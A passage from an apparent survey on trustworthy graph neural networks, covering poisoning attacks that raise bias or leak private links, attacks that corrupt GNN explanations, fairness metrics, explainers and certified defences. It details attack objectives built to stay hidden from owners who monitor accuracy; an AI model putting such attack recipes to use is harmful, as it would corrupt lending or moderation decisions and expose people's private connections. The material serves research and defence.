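3. Link them in pairs until the budget runs out.

Message passing makes the two sets of people look more alike. The model then rejects more people in group 1 who deserve approval and approves more in group 0 who don't, and both errors widen the gap. Linking people with different labels within one group works less reliably because it adds both false positives and false negatives to that group, and these partly cancel out.

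Hussain and colleagues tested budgets of 5% to 30% of the edges on two Pokec graphs and on DBLP, a network of computer scientists with gender as the sensitive attribute. On Pokec-z, the more effective direction of attack brought the SPD to about 0.2 in absolute value with a 10% budget, while accuracy hardly changed. The opposite direction needed a 20% budget because it first had to undo the existing bias. A 10% budget, which they call low, means about 62,000 new friendships on this graph. With larger budgets the effect eventually shrank, probably because the attacked nodes had so many links to the other class that the GNN could learn from this pattern.

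FairGNN, NIFTY and random edge dropping all failed to stop the attack. PR-BCD, which lowers accuracy effectively, had little effect on fairness, so a model's resistance to attacks on accuracy is weak evidence that it will resist attacks on fairness.

The effect of links between groups depends on who is linked, which is why this result seems to contradict the averaging example, where such links removed the gap. Wo and colleagues' method, Fair-ICD, replaces same-group neighbours with the most similar people from the other group. On Pokec-n, this raised the average number of cross-group links from 0.73 to 8.13, the parity gap fell to 0.67 points, and accuracy rose slightly. The attackers instead link people who differ in both group and label. A policy of encouraging contact between groups could therefore help or harm, depending on whom it brings together.

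### G-FairAttack and FATE

Hussain and colleagues chose pairs at random within the two sets. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on Fairness of Graph Neural Networks*, instead searched for the most harmful edges. Their attack, G-FairAttack, tries to

maximise the parity gap over A′, with at most Δ flipped edges and |L(A′) − L(A)| ≤ ε

where L is the classification loss on the training nodes. The second condition keeps the attack hidden from an owner who monitors the model's performance.

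The attacker doesn't know which fairness method the victim uses, if any. Zhang and colleagues therefore train the surrogate to reduce the total variation between the groups, which adds up the differences between their two distributions of predicted scores. Total variation is never smaller than the parity gap or the Wasserstein distance, so making it small keeps both of them small, whichever one the victim's training uses. The attack then flips one edge at a time, testing the actual effect of promising flips instead of relying on gradients. A flip scores higher the more it widens the gap, and lower the more it changes the loss.

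The table gives parity gaps in percentage points before and after G-FairAttack changed the graph of an already trained model. The attack could change at most 5% of the edges on Facebook and Pokec and 1% on Credit, a graph of credit-card customers. The regularised model's training loss includes the parity gap.

| Victim model | Facebook | Pokec | Credit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Graph convolutional network | 5.30 → 8.13 | 7.13 → 5.08 | 13.30 → 13.64 |
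| Regularised | 3.06 → 6.84 | 2.41 → 6.03 | 0.63 → 3.01 |
| FairGNN | 2.00 → 3.23 | 1.37 → 2.63 | 2.65 → 2.79 |
| EDITS | 0.27 → 5.55 | 1.89 → 4.25 | 7.49 → 7.56 |

Accuracy changed by at most 1.11 points. The attack clearly increased the regularised model's bias on all three graphs. FairGNN's results are less certain because each is an average of only three runs, and its increases in bias on Facebook and Credit are smaller than the standard deviations. On Pokec, the attack made the ordinary network fairer.

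EDITS became less fair even under random changes. On Facebook, flipping random edges raised its gap from 0.27 to 4.65, compared with 5.55 under G-FairAttack. On Credit, the random attack and G-FairAttack produced the same accuracy and gap. A repaired graph may therefore lose much of its fairness under any disturbance, so G-FairAttack's choice of edges explains only part of the increase in bias here.

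*Deceptive Fairness Attacks on Graphs via Meta Learning* (Kang, Xia and colleagues, 2024) introduces FATE, which treats poisoning as a two-level optimisation problem and solves it with meta-gradients, much as Metattack does for accuracy. The attacker can choose which definition of fairness to attack, and the experiments covered statistical parity and individual fairness. Kang and colleagues report that FATE increased bias in models with and without fairness measures while preserving the models' performance on the main task. The fairness-aware models attacked included FairGNN and InFoRM-GNN, which is designed for individual fairness.

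### Fairness attacks with new accounts

*Are Your Models Still Fair?* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2024) presents NIFA, an attack that adds new nodes instead of changing links between existing users. Its "uncertainty maximisation" principle is to aim the new nodes at people whose predictions are easy to change. Its "homophily increase" principle is to link each new node to people of one group only, so that more of the messages stay within groups. This is the mechanism from the averaging example, whereas the attack by Hussain and colleagues linked opposites. NIFA also optimises the new nodes' features.

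Luo and colleagues report that adding only 1% more nodes significantly damaged the fairness of both ordinary and fairness-aware GNNs on three real datasets, with only a slight effect on the models' usefulness. In a network of 66,000 users, 1% would be 660 accounts, each with its own links. They suggest defending against the attack by selecting reliable training nodes, strengthening connections between groups and auditing fairness. An audit measures fairness directly, which is useful because the attacker tries to keep accuracy normal.

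### Fair scores with many false positives

A model can also score well on fairness without being useful. If it approves everyone, both groups have an approval rate of 100%, and SPD and EOD are zero. *FairGSE* (Ye, Lu and colleagues, 2025) found that several recent methods come close to approving everyone. The table shows their results on Credit, in percent. The false positive rate is the share of people with an unfavourable true label who receive the favourable prediction.

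| Method | Accuracy | Parity gap | False positive rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Graph convolutional network | 75.71 | 14.63 | 45.96 |
| EDITS | 73.35 | 11.54 | 42.73 |
| FairVGNN | 70.79 | 3.06 | 90.70 |
| DAB-GNN | 77.02 | 1.61 | 78.36 |
| FairGP | 77.96 | 0.74 | 84.67 |
| FairSIN | 77.88 | 0.52 | 99.76 |
| FairGSE | 75.08 | 5.09 | 41.45 |

FairSIN has the smallest gap and almost the highest accuracy, yet it gives nearly everybody the favourable prediction. Accuracy doesn't reveal this because a model that gave everybody the favourable prediction would be right 78% of the time. Ye and colleagues are inconsistent about what the favourable class means. They describe FairSIN as labelling nearly all customers defaulters, but elsewhere warn that such models accept people with poor credit. The second reading fits better because most customers in such data presumably pay their bills.

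A combined score can make the problem worse. Pérez-Peralta and colleagues summarise accuracy and fairness as the distance to a perfect model,

√((1 − accuracy)² + SPD²)

where lower is better. With the figures in the table, FairSIN scores 0.22, FairGSE 0.25 and the ordinary network 0.28. The measure would select the model that approves almost everyone.

The effect is much weaker when the labels are balanced. On Pokec-n, where 51% of labels are favourable, FairSIN had a false positive rate of 23.92%, lower than the ordinary network's 27.06%. On Pokec-z, FairVGNN's rate was 58.96%, but it varied greatly between runs.

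FairGSE, the method that Ye and colleagues propose, gives each existing edge a weight and adjusts the weights to maximise the graph's structural entropy. This quantity is high when nodes have similar total edge weights and much of that weight lies on links between groups. They prove that

SPD ≤ √(2(H_max − H))

where H is the graph's entropy. Unfortunately, H can never exceed log₂ n for a graph of n nodes, while their H_max is log₂ n plus the entropy of the group sizes. For Pokec-n, where about a third of users belong to the smaller group, the difference is at least 0.9 bits. The bound is then at least 1.3, and no gap can exceed 1.

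The case for FairGSE therefore depends on its experiments, which are encouraging but less dramatic than the paper's headline figure, a 39% lower false positive rate. That figure compares FairGSE with FairVGNN, which had the next smallest parity gap on Pokec-n. On the same dataset, FairGP's false positive rate was 18.98%, only slightly above FairGSE's 18.46%. On Credit, FairGSE had fewer false positives than the ordinary network and cut the parity gap by about two-thirds, but its gap was still almost ten times FairSIN's.

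### When the sensitive attribute is unknown

Most of these methods require data on group membership, which privacy law may prevent the owner from collecting. One response is to predict each person's group and then enforce fairness between the predicted groups. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Grad2Fair*, warn that wrong predictions can make the fairness constraints useless or even harmful.

In the lender example, the model approves 60 of 100 people in group 0 and 45 of 100 in group 1. If the attribute predictor wrongly places 25 rejected members of group 1 in group 0, the predicted group 0 has 125 members and an approval rate of 48%, while the predicted group 1 has 75 members and a rate of 60%. The lender would conclude that group 0 is at a disadvantage, and correcting that apparent disadvantage would widen the real gap.

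Zhu and colleagues avoid predicting the attribute and instead use the gradients of misclassified training nodes, which measure how each node's error would change the model. Across seven artificial graphs with increasing bias, the difference between the groups' average gradients had a correlation of 0.93 with the parity gap. Their method, Grad2Fair, first trains a model in a way that exaggerates its biases, then uses that model's gradients to decide which nodes should count more in a second round of training. They report better results than earlier methods in most cases.

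Gradients might carry this information because, with the usual loss, the gradient with respect to a node's score is p − y, where p is the predicted probability and y is the true label. It is above 0.5 for a false positive and below −0.5 for a false negative. If one group suffers mostly false negatives and the other benefits from false positives, the SPD widens and the two groups' gradients will differ.

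The same reasoning suggests a weakness in GradDist, the measure of bias that Zhu and colleagues propose for when the groups are unknown. It uses the distance between peaks in the distribution of gradients, but a model that makes both kinds of error could produce two peaks even if the errors fell equally on both groups. The groups' gradients also don't always differ. They hardly overlapped on the German credit dataset but overlapped completely on Pokec-z. An owner who doesn't know the groups can't tell which case applies.

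## Explanations, and how they can be attacked

If a bank freezes an account because of a GNN's prediction, the customer may ask which payments led to the decision. An explanation is a small set of nodes, edges or features that supposedly accounts for the prediction. For example, if a model predicts that a molecule causes mutations, the explanation might be a nitro group (one nitrogen and two oxygen atoms), which chemists know to be mutagenic.

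Factual explanations identify the parts of the graph that support the prediction. A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change that would alter the prediction, such as removing one payment. An evasion attacker looks for a similar change, and *ATEX-CF* (2026) uses ideas from attacks to find better counterfactuals. Earlier counterfactual methods mostly removed edges, while attacks mostly add them.

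### Models that are interpretable by design

Some GNNs produce an explanation as part of the prediction. Dai (2021), in *Towards Self-Explainable Graph Neural Network*, proposed one that finds the K labelled nodes most similar to an unlabelled node, in both features and local structure, and uses them to classify it. A user can inspect those K nodes as the explanation. Post-hoc methods instead search for an explanation of a GNN that has already been trained. Dai argues that these explanations can misrepresent the model because they don't come directly from it. Models that are interpretable by design also produce explanations faster, but Wu and colleagues note that building them requires domain knowledge.

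A built-in explanation can still be unfaithful to the model. *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?* (Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues, 2023) tested several models with built-in explanations and found limitations in both the models and the measures of faithfulness. One reason, given in *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025), is that a minimal explanation may leave out other causes of the prediction. Suppose a molecule has two nitro groups and either would be enough for the prediction. The smallest explanation includes only one, but deleting that group doesn't change the prediction because the other remains. The paper proves that on some tasks such explanations have zero faithfulness.

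### GNNExplainer

Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019), in *GNNExplainer*, introduced a post-hoc method that works with any message-passing GNN. Within the neighbourhood that can affect a prediction, GNNExplainer looks for the subgraph S that maximises the mutual information

MI(Y, S) = H(Y) − H(Y | S)

Y is the class, with probabilities given by the model, and the entropy H measures how uncertain the prediction is. With two classes, H is 1 bit if the probabilities are 50% and 50%, and 0.47 bits if they are 90% and 10%. H(Y) is fixed because the model is already trained, so the best S is the subgraph on which the model's prediction is least uncertain.

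Taken literally, this objective could select a subgraph that makes the model confident in a different class. Ying and colleagues optimise a version that avoids this by using the probability of the predicted class y.

Even a neighbourhood with 30 edges has more than a billion possible subgraphs. GNNExplainer therefore gives each edge a weight m between 0 and 1, called a mask, and uses gradient descent to minimise

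−log P(y | A ∘ m, X) + λ₁ Σ m + λ₂ Σ h(m)

where A ∘ m is the adjacency matrix with every edge multiplied by its weight. The first term is small when the masked graph still gives the original prediction. The second is the size penalty. In the third, h(m) = −m log m − (1 − m) log(1 − m), which is zero at 0 and 1 and largest at 0.5, so it pushes each weight towards a clear yes or no. The numbers λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the two penalties.

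Suppose including an edge raises the probability of y from 0.90 to 0.95. The first term falls by log(0.95/0.90), or about 0.054, so the edge is just worth including if λ₁ is 0.05, but not if λ₁ is 0.1. Without the penalty, the explanation would keep every edge that helped even slightly.

GNNExplainer learns a similar mask for features. It replaces masked features with values sampled from the data, because setting a feature to zero would reveal little if its value was already close to zero. Finally, it drops the edges with low weights and returns a small subgraph and a short list of features.

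Ying and colleagues tested GNNExplainer on graphs for which they knew the right explanation. In one, they attached 80 "houses" of five nodes each to a random graph, and each node's class depended on its position in a house, so the right explanation was the edges of the house. On four graphs with planted patterns, GNNExplainer was on average 17.1% more accurate than gradients or attention weights. However, they set the explanation's size to match the planted pattern, which a user with real data wouldn't know.

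### PGExplainer

GNNExplainer has to optimise a new mask for every prediction. Luo, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network*, instead trained one network, PGExplainer, to explain many predictions:

1. For each edge, the network takes the GNN's representations of the two end nodes and computes a score ω. When explaining a node's class, it also takes the representation of that node, because an edge may matter for one node and not for another.
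2. It draws a random weight for each edge, σ((log ε − log(1 − ε) + ω)/τ), where σ is the sigmoid function, ε is a random number between 0 and 1, and a small τ keeps most weights near 0 or 1.
3. The GNN makes a prediction from the weighted graph.
4. Training adjusts the explainer so that this prediction matches the original one, with a penalty on the size of the explanation.

Once trained, PGExplainer can explain a new prediction by scoring its edges once. Luo and colleagues found it up to 108 times faster than GNNExplainer, not counting PGExplainer's training time. It was also up to 24.7% more accurate at explaining graph classifications. Unlike GNNExplainer, it explains only edges, not features.

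Ying and colleagues counted it as a success that GNNExplainer picked out carbon rings in mutagenic molecules. Luo and colleagues object that the rings are also common in non-mutagenic molecules, so they can't explain why some molecules are mutagenic and others aren't.

### Measures of quality

Accuracy compares an explanation with a known answer, such as the edges of a house-shaped pattern that researchers planted in the graph. But a trained model may not use that pattern. *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs* (2026) applied the same explanation method to two GNNs on graphs with planted patterns. Accuracy was 0.51 for a graph isomorphism network and 0.26 for a graph attention network. The lower score could mean that the explanation was wrong or that the graph attention network relied on something else. Results also depend on the random start of the GNN's training, which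 is why *Robust Surrogate Modeling for Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2025) averages its results over ten trained models.

Faithfulness, also called fidelity, needs no known answer. It measures how the prediction changes when one deletes the explanation S from the graph G, or deletes everything else:

Fid₊ = P(y | G) − P(y | G without S)

Fid₋ = P(y | G) − P(y | S)

Suppose a model gives a molecule with 40 edges a 90% probability of being mutagenic, and the explanation consists of four of those edges. Deleting the four lowers the probability to 25%, a drop (Fid₊) of 0.65, so they were necessary. Keeping only the four lowers it to 85%, a drop (Fid₋) of 0.05, so they were nearly sufficient. A good explanation has a high Fid₊ and a low Fid₋. *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) describes a score that is the harmonic mean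 of Fid₊ and 1 − Fid₋, which is 0.77 here with equal weights. Readers need to check each paper's definitions, because Dai, Zhao and colleagues use the plus sign for a test that adds edges back and the minus sign for one that removes them.

Sparsity is the share of edges that the explanation leaves out, or 36/40 = 90% in this example. An explanation that included the whole graph would have a perfect Fid₋ but be useless to the user, so researchers usually report fidelity at several levels of sparsity. *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2022) points out that the same level can affect graphs differently. At 90% sparsity, a graph with 100 edges keeps ten, while one with 20 edges keeps only two, too few to show a ring of five atoms.

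Stability measures how much an explanation changes when the graph changes slightly. *Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Graph Neural Networks* (2021) tested this by adding random noise that left the prediction unchanged, then comparing the eight edges that scored highest before the noise with the new scores. GNNExplainer was the least stable method on most datasets, and PGExplainer was generally more stable, probably because it learns from many graphs at once. Some methods are unstable even when the graph stays the same. *Provably Robust Explainable Graph Neural Networks against Graph Perturbation Attacks* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2025) confirmed that GNNExplainer can give significantly different explanations from one run to the next.

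### Why deleting edges can mislead

Fidelity is measured from the model's predictions on graphs with edges missing, such as four edges cut out of a molecule, but the model learned from complete graphs. *GInX-Eval* (2023) explains that the prediction may change because the graph is unlike the training data, rather than because it has lost important information. The risk is greater for graphs than for images because edges are discrete.

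In the example, deleting the four named edges lowered the probability from 90% to 25%. If deleting four other edges at random lowered it to 40%, much of the drop would probably have little to do with the explanation. The 2026 benchmark of graph foundation models includes a similar random comparison. This check takes little computation, but deleting random edges may damage the graph less than deleting a connected group.

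One could also train the model further on graphs with missing edges to make them familiar, but the score would then describe the retrained model, which may rely on different edges. *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (2023) instead proposes a family of fidelity scores designed to stay reliable under many such distribution shifts.

*A Completion-Aware Framework for Impactful Counterfactual Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2026) warns that fidelity can't show whether a drop in the model's confidence comes from an unfamiliar graph, and that fidelity also depends on the size of the explanation. It favours motif proximity, which measures how close the suggested changes are to the known pattern. This avoids the problem of unfamiliar graphs but requires knowing the correct pattern in advance.

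Recent comparisons have found no single best explainer. Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, scored explanations of structure and of features separately. Some explainers were consistently on the Pareto front (no other method beat them on one measure without doing worse on another), but none was best everywhere. *A Comparative Study of Counterfactual Explainers for Graph Neural Networks* (2026) also found no overall winner among methods that can add edges as well as remove them. A bank therefore has to decide which measure matters most before choosing an explainer.

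### Attacks that change only the explanation

Published explanations can help attackers infer private links or copy the model. *How Explanations Leak the Decision Logic* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2025) shows such copying with molecule classifiers. An attacker can also corrupt the explanation. *Graph Neural Network Explanations are Fragile* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a malicious Facebook user who befriends ordinary users. The model still flags the account, but the explanation now attributes the flag to the new friends, and a moderator may investigate them instead.

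Their attacker knows the loss that the explainer minimises and which edges it names, but not the mask values or the GNN's parameters. The altered graph must meet four conditions:

- It still contains every edge in the original explanation. Otherwise the attacker could simply delete them.
- The number of added and removed edges is within the perturbation budget.
- The degree distribution passes the same kind of test as in Nettack, with a stricter limit of about 0.00016 instead of 0.004.
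- The GNN's prediction is still correct.

Within these limits, the attacker tries to push as many of the original edges as possible out of the explanation. Finding the best changes exactly takes too much computation, so Li and colleagues propose two approximations. The loss-based attack fixes the mask on the edges in the original explanation, then looks for other edges whose addition or removal would most change the explainer's loss.

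The deduction-based attack imitates how the explainer learns. Gradient descent raises the mask on an edge only if that lowers the loss. If the loss is 1.2 when the named edges have a mask of 0, and 0.4 when they have a mask of 1, the explainer will select them. The attacker estimates this difference, averaged over several mask values, and looks for changes to the graph that shrink it. Both attacks then try each way of dividing the budget between additions and removals, and keep the permitted graph that changes the explanation most.

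For MUTAG, a dataset of molecules, the table shows the percentage of edges in the original explanation that were missing from the new one after the attacker changed two edges. GSAT is a third explainer that learns edge weights.

| Explainer | Random changes | Loss-based | Deduction-based |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GNNExplainer | 34.55 | 63.40 | 64.80 |
| PGExplainer | 44.66 | 64.80 | 64.80 |
| GSAT | 26.08 | 68.50 | 69.90 |

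Random changes replaced a quarter to nearly half of each explanation, so the attacker's choice of changes accounts for only part of the damage. For GNNExplainer, some of the change may be variation between runs. The attack on GSAT is the clearest success, replacing 44 percentage points more of the explanation than random changes did. None of the four conditions requires an altered molecule to be chemically possible, so the result is less worrying for chemistry than for social networks.

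The altered graphs also misled explainers that the attack wasn't designed for. On MUTAG, the deduction-based attack replaced 34.5% to 53.5% of the edges identified by four such explainers, compared with 11.4% to 18.5% for random changes. The attack was weaker when the attacker had to guess the explainer's loss. Li and colleagues report that it still beat both of their baselines, but against PGExplainer on MUTAG it replaced 49.0% of the edges, while a baseline that deletes the highest-scoring edges outside the explanation replaced 55.6%. That baseline needs to see the mask, though, which the attacker normally can't.

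A defender who compared the original and altered graphs using two standard similarity measures would have found them more than 95% alike. *Explainable Graph Neural Networks Under Fire* (2024) presents GXAttack, a white-box attack that also changes the explanation but not the prediction. The paper criticises an earlier attack for changing both, because the altered graph may then be a genuinely different case.

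The same objection can apply even when the prediction does not change. If the model relies on the new edges, an explanation that includes them is faithful, and the problem is in the model. Measuring fidelity on the altered graph would help to show whether the explainer was misled or the model now makes the same prediction for a different reason.

### XGNNCert

In 2025, Li and colleagues published XGNNCert, the first certified defence for GNN explanations. For a given graph, it guarantees that after any M edge changes the prediction stays the same and at least λ of the k edges in the explanation remain. It adapts the partition-and-vote method, and has three steps:

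1. A hash function assigns every possible pair of nodes to one of T groups, and the graph's real edges in each group form one subgraph.
2. Each subgraph also receives all the pairs from a random 30% of the other groups, whether or not the graph has edges there.
3. The GNN classifies every subgraph. Those that agree with the majority class then vote for the 30% of edges with the highest explanation scores, and the k real edges with the most votes form the explanation.

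The second step is necessary because a subgraph with a small fraction of the edges contains too little information for the explainer. On graphs with planted house motifs, explanation accuracy was 5.3% without the extra pairs and 72.5% with them. The extra pairs don't depend on which edges the attacker changes, so each changed edge still affects only one subgraph and the proof still holds.

As in other voting certificates, each change can narrow the gap between a named edge and a rival by two votes. If k is 5 and λ is 3, the attacker succeeds only if at least three rivals enter the explanation. When the third-ranked named edge has 41 votes and the third-strongest rival has 28, the gap is 13, so the explanation is safe against up to six changes. The rivals include missing edges that the attacker could add. The vote on the class must also withstand these changes.

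On the house graphs, XGNNCert guaranteed that at least two of the explanation's five edges would remain after an average of 6.2 changes, so an attacker could still replace the other three. In practice, the 2024 attack with two changed edges replaced only 7.44% of the edges in XGNNCert's explanations, compared with 48.39% for V-InfoR, an earlier defence without a guarantee. On Benzene, a set of molecules, the figures were 1.44% and 83.82%.

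The method runs the explainer T times (70 by default), although the runs can be done in parallel. The hash also uses node numbers, so renumbering a molecule's atoms could change its explanation, but Li and colleagues found that performance stayed fairly stable. In their results, XGNNCert loses some accuracy even when there is no attack, although they claim it doesn't. At the default setting, PGExplainer's accuracy on Benzene falls from 55.2% to 46.8%.

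The certificate guarantees that an explanation is stable but not that it is correct, so an explainer that always returned the same irrelevant edges could receive a perfect certificate. On Benzene, more than half of the edges that XGNNCert returns are wrong before any attack, and the guarantee covers them as well as the correct ones.

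## How robustness, privacy, fairness and explainability affect one another

A bank that explains why it froze an account may reveal whom the customer has paid, and adding noise to hide the payments may make the bank's model less accurate or less fair. Zhang and colleagues list many such relations in their survey and mark each as "clear" or "potential". A developer also needs to know whether anyone has tested a relation by changing one aspect of a model and measuring the effect on another.

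### Tested and untested relations

Some of the relations in the survey are cases where work on one property uses tools made for another. Attackers have used GNNExplainer to decide where to attach a backdoor trigger, and defenders have used explainers to look for edges that an attacker may have changed. These methods don't show whether a model that is easier to explain is more or less robust.

Other relations are based on analogy. Counterfactual fairness and robustness both require a prediction to stay the same when part of the input changes, so the survey suggests that methods for robustness can also improve fairness. Its example is NIFTY, which alters sensitive attributes during training much as adversarial training alters edges. But a model that is robust to one kind of change may not be robust to another. In tests by Hussain and colleagues, NIFTY failed to stop an attack on fairness that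 added edges.

The survey also argues that fair representations help privacy, because a sensitive attribute is hard to infer from representations that no longer contain it. This is plausible if the removal worked, but removing the attribute doesn't keep the graph's links private.

The survey cites an experimental study of one conflict, between individual fairness and the privacy of links. Its 2024 version still left the interaction between explainability and privacy to future work, although *Private Graph Extraction via Feature Explanations* (Olatunji and Funke, 2022) had already measured how much private information explanations leak.

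### Explanations that reveal links

An explanation that names edges reveals them directly, so Olatunji and Funke studied explanations that only score features. In their example, a company's product department holds data on users' behaviour, and its marketing department holds the links between users. Marketing trains a GNN on both and returns predictions with feature scores to the product department, which may seem safe because that department already has the features.

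The simplest of these attacks, ExplainSim, calculates the cosine similarity between the explanations for each pair of nodes and guesses that the most similar pairs are linked. Suppose an explainer marks each of five words 1 if it mattered and 0 if it didn't. Explanations of (1, 1, 0, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 0, 0, 0) have a similarity of 0.82, while (0, 0, 1, 1, 0) has a similarity of zero to both. The attack works because linked nodes often get the same class for similar reasons.

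The table shows the attack's AUC on equal numbers of linked and unlinked pairs, where random guessing scores about 0.5. Bitcoin is a network of trading accounts with only eight features. The last column shows how often predictions on Cora stayed the same after random noise replaced the features outside the explanation.

| Source of the attacker's guess | Cora | Cora-ML | Bitcoin | Faithfulness on Cora |
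| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradients | 0.984 | 0.890 | 0.681 | 0.23 |
| Zorro, which selects a small set of features | 0.871 | 0.806 | 0.427 | 0.89 |
| GraphLIME, which fits a simple model around each node | 0.505 | 0.520 | 0.504 | 0.19 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.537 | 0.484 | 0.551 | 0.74 |
| Features alone, without explanations | 0.799 | 0.706 | 0.535 | – |

Gradient explanations leaked the most, although they described the model poorly on Cora. The best attack without explanations scored 0.856 on Cora, and it needed access to the model's parameters.

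GNNExplainer leaked little because it gave every word in Cora almost the same score, which also made its explanations of little use to its users. The entropy of the scores was 7.27, the maximum for 1,433 words (ln 1,433).

Olatunji and Funke attribute the weak results on Bitcoin partly to its small number of features. But Bitcoin leaks more than the low scores suggest. One attack that used gradient explanations and labels had an AUC of 0.229, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing, so reversing its ranking would give 0.771. An attacker would have to know that the ranking needed reversing, but could find this out from a few known links.

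### The cost of noisy explanations

To protect the links, Olatunji and Funke add noise to Zorro's explanations, in which each feature is marked 1 or 0. According to their formula, each mark flips with probability 1/(1 + e^ε). At the strongest setting, ε = 0.0001, the attack's AUC on Cora fell from 0.87 to 0.56. Faithfulness fell only from 0.89 to 0.84, and the noisy explanations kept about 75% of the words in the originals.

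The effect is worse than these figures suggest. When all marked words count equally, the entropy of an explanation is the logarithm of their number. The entropy rose from 1.83 to 5.91, so a typical explanation grew from about six words to about 370. A user could not pick out the four or five genuine ones.

The published figures also don't fit the formula. At ε = 0.0001, the flip probability is almost exactly one half, so only half of the original words should remain and the explanation should contain about 716 words. Both figures instead fit a flip probability of about one quarter, which would mean a privacy loss of ln 3, or about 1.1, per word and about 1,570 for a whole explanation, whereas the paper gives 0.14. The measured drop in the attack's success still counts as evidence, but the formal guarantee probably doesn't cover the explanations in the experiment.

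### Fairness that exposes links

Individual fairness requires similar people to receive similar predictions, and link stealing relies on linked people having similar predictions. Zhang, Yuan and Pan (2023), in *Unraveling Privacy Risks of Individual Fairness in Graph Neural Networks*, examined what happens when a developer enforces the first. They added a term to the training loss that is proportional to

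Σ Sᵢⱼ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖², summed over pairs of nodes

where y is a node's list of predicted probabilities and S is the Jaccard similarity of two nodes' sets of neighbours, with each node counted as its own neighbour. S is positive only for nodes one or two steps apart. The term therefore pulls together the predictions of all linked pairs, but only those unlinked pairs that share a neighbour.

Suppose the average distance between predictions is 0.3 for linked pairs and 0.9 for unlinked pairs. If fair training lowers the linked average to 0.2 and brings 1% of the unlinked pairs closer by 0.1, the unlinked average falls only to 0.899. The gap widens from 0.6 to 0.699, which makes links easier to detect.

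This argument holds only if the graph is sparse. The published proof understates how common two-step pairs are because it omits a factor of about n, the number of nodes. If every node has d neighbours, roughly d² others are within two steps of it. On Cora, where d = 4, that is about 0.6% of the graph, so the conclusion still holds. In a network of 10,000 people with 100 friends each, it could be nearly everyone.

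In the experiments, the fairness term raised the AUC of link-stealing attacks by 1.5% to 3.5% for graph convolutional and graph attention networks on three citation graphs. For GraphSAGE, the AUC fell slightly on Cora and Citeseer but rose by 3.4% on PubMed. On Credit, which is less homophilous, it fell by 15.6% for a graph convolutional network. Zhang and colleagues accept that the conflict between fairness and privacy may be weak or absent on less homophilous graphs, and that it may depend on how one defines similarity.

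Their method, PPFR, is meant to improve fairness without exposing links. It first trains a model normally, then fine-tunes it by giving more weight to training nodes that reduce bias and adding false links between nodes with different predicted classes. The false links bring the predictions of unlinked nodes closer together, which narrows the gap that the attacker uses. The table shows percentage changes for a graph convolutional network on Cora. The accuracy figures were calculated from the published scores.

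| Method | Bias | AUC of link stealing | Accuracy | Combined score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fairness term | −35.5 | +1.8 | −0.9 | −0.744 |
| Fairness term and EdgeRand | −74.5 | −18.2 | −43 | 0.317 |
| PPFR | −11.8 | −0.7 | −6 | 0.015 |

PPFR avoided a small increase in leakage but lost two-thirds of the improvement in fairness and some accuracy. That is a poor trade-off unless the links are very sensitive. The combined score multiplies the changes in bias and leakage and divides by the size of the change in accuracy, so a higher score is meant to be better. EdgeRand scores about twenty times as high as PPFR, although its model lost 43% of its accuracy.

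Noise added to protect privacy can also make a model less fair. On the Citeseer dataset, the combination with EdgeRand raised the graph convolutional network's bias by 38.7%. On the Credit dataset, with noise from a similar method, bias rose almost 29-fold.

### Unequal exposure to link stealing

An average leakage figure can hide a group at much higher risk. If an attack finds half of the 900 links in one group and 95 of the 100 in another, the overall rate is 54.5%, far below the second group's 95%. The survey by Zhang and colleagues describes a study that extends fairness to this problem. The study analysed mathematically why some edges are more vulnerable than others, then used a group-based attack to show the risk in practice.

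Links within a class and links between classes are also not equally easy to infer. Ding, Duan and colleagues (2023) found in *VertexSerum* that 81% of linked pairs in Cora belong to the same class, compared with 18% of unlinked pairs. An attack can therefore score well by detecting whether two nodes share a class. When the researchers tested an existing attack only on pairs within one class, its AUC fell from 0.907 to 0.874 on Cora, and from 0.919 to 0.813 on a graph of photography products from Amazon.

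### Poisoning a graph to reveal its links

VertexSerum is a poisoning attack designed to make links within a class easier to infer. The attacker supplies about 10% of the training graph, as one of several organisations that pool their data might, and can query the finished model:

1. Choose a class and train a shadow GNN on the attacker's own part of the graph.
2. Slightly change the features of the attacker's nodes in that class, and submit them for training.
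3. After the owner has trained the model, query it for those nodes.
4. Train a link detector on pairs of them, since the attacker knows which are linked.
5. Apply the detector to other pairs in the class.

In step 2, the attacker uses gradients to increase

−α Σ‖f(u) − f(v)‖² + β Σ(1 − cos(f(u), f(v)))² + λL

where f is the shadow model's output. The first sum covers linked pairs and is smallest when their predictions match. The second covers unlinked pairs and grows as their predictions diverge. L is the ordinary classification loss. Ding and colleagues include it because training on features that raise the loss resembles adversarial training. The model learns to ignore small differences in features, so linked nodes with similar features should get even more similar predictions.

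If that reasoning is right, making a model more robust can make it less private, but the evidence is thin. Raising λ from 0.1 to 1 increased the attack's AUC by more than 0.01 in only three of nine settings, and the published comparison doesn't include a version without the term.

The paper reports that VertexSerum improved AUC by 9.8% on average over an earlier attack, but most of the gain came from a better link detector. Averaged over four graphs and three GNNs, the earlier attack scored 0.877. The new detector alone raised this to 0.940, and adding poisoning raised it to 0.963. With the old detector, poisoning made almost no difference (0.879). The poisoned models were about as accurate as clean ones, so an owner who monitored accuracy would be unlikely to notice the attack.

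### Differential privacy as protection against poisoning

Differential privacy limits how much one training record can affect the model, so it should also limit the damage a poisoner can do. In *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019) derive this limit for machine learning in general. They assign each possible model a loss for the attacker, such as its distance from the model the attacker wants, and write J for the average loss over the randomness of training.

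With δ = 0, changing one record can lower the probability of any set of outcomes by a factor of at most e^ε. The average cost adds up such probabilities, so it can fall by no more than the same factor. Changing k records repeats the argument k times:

J(poisoned) ≥ e^(−kε) × J(clean)

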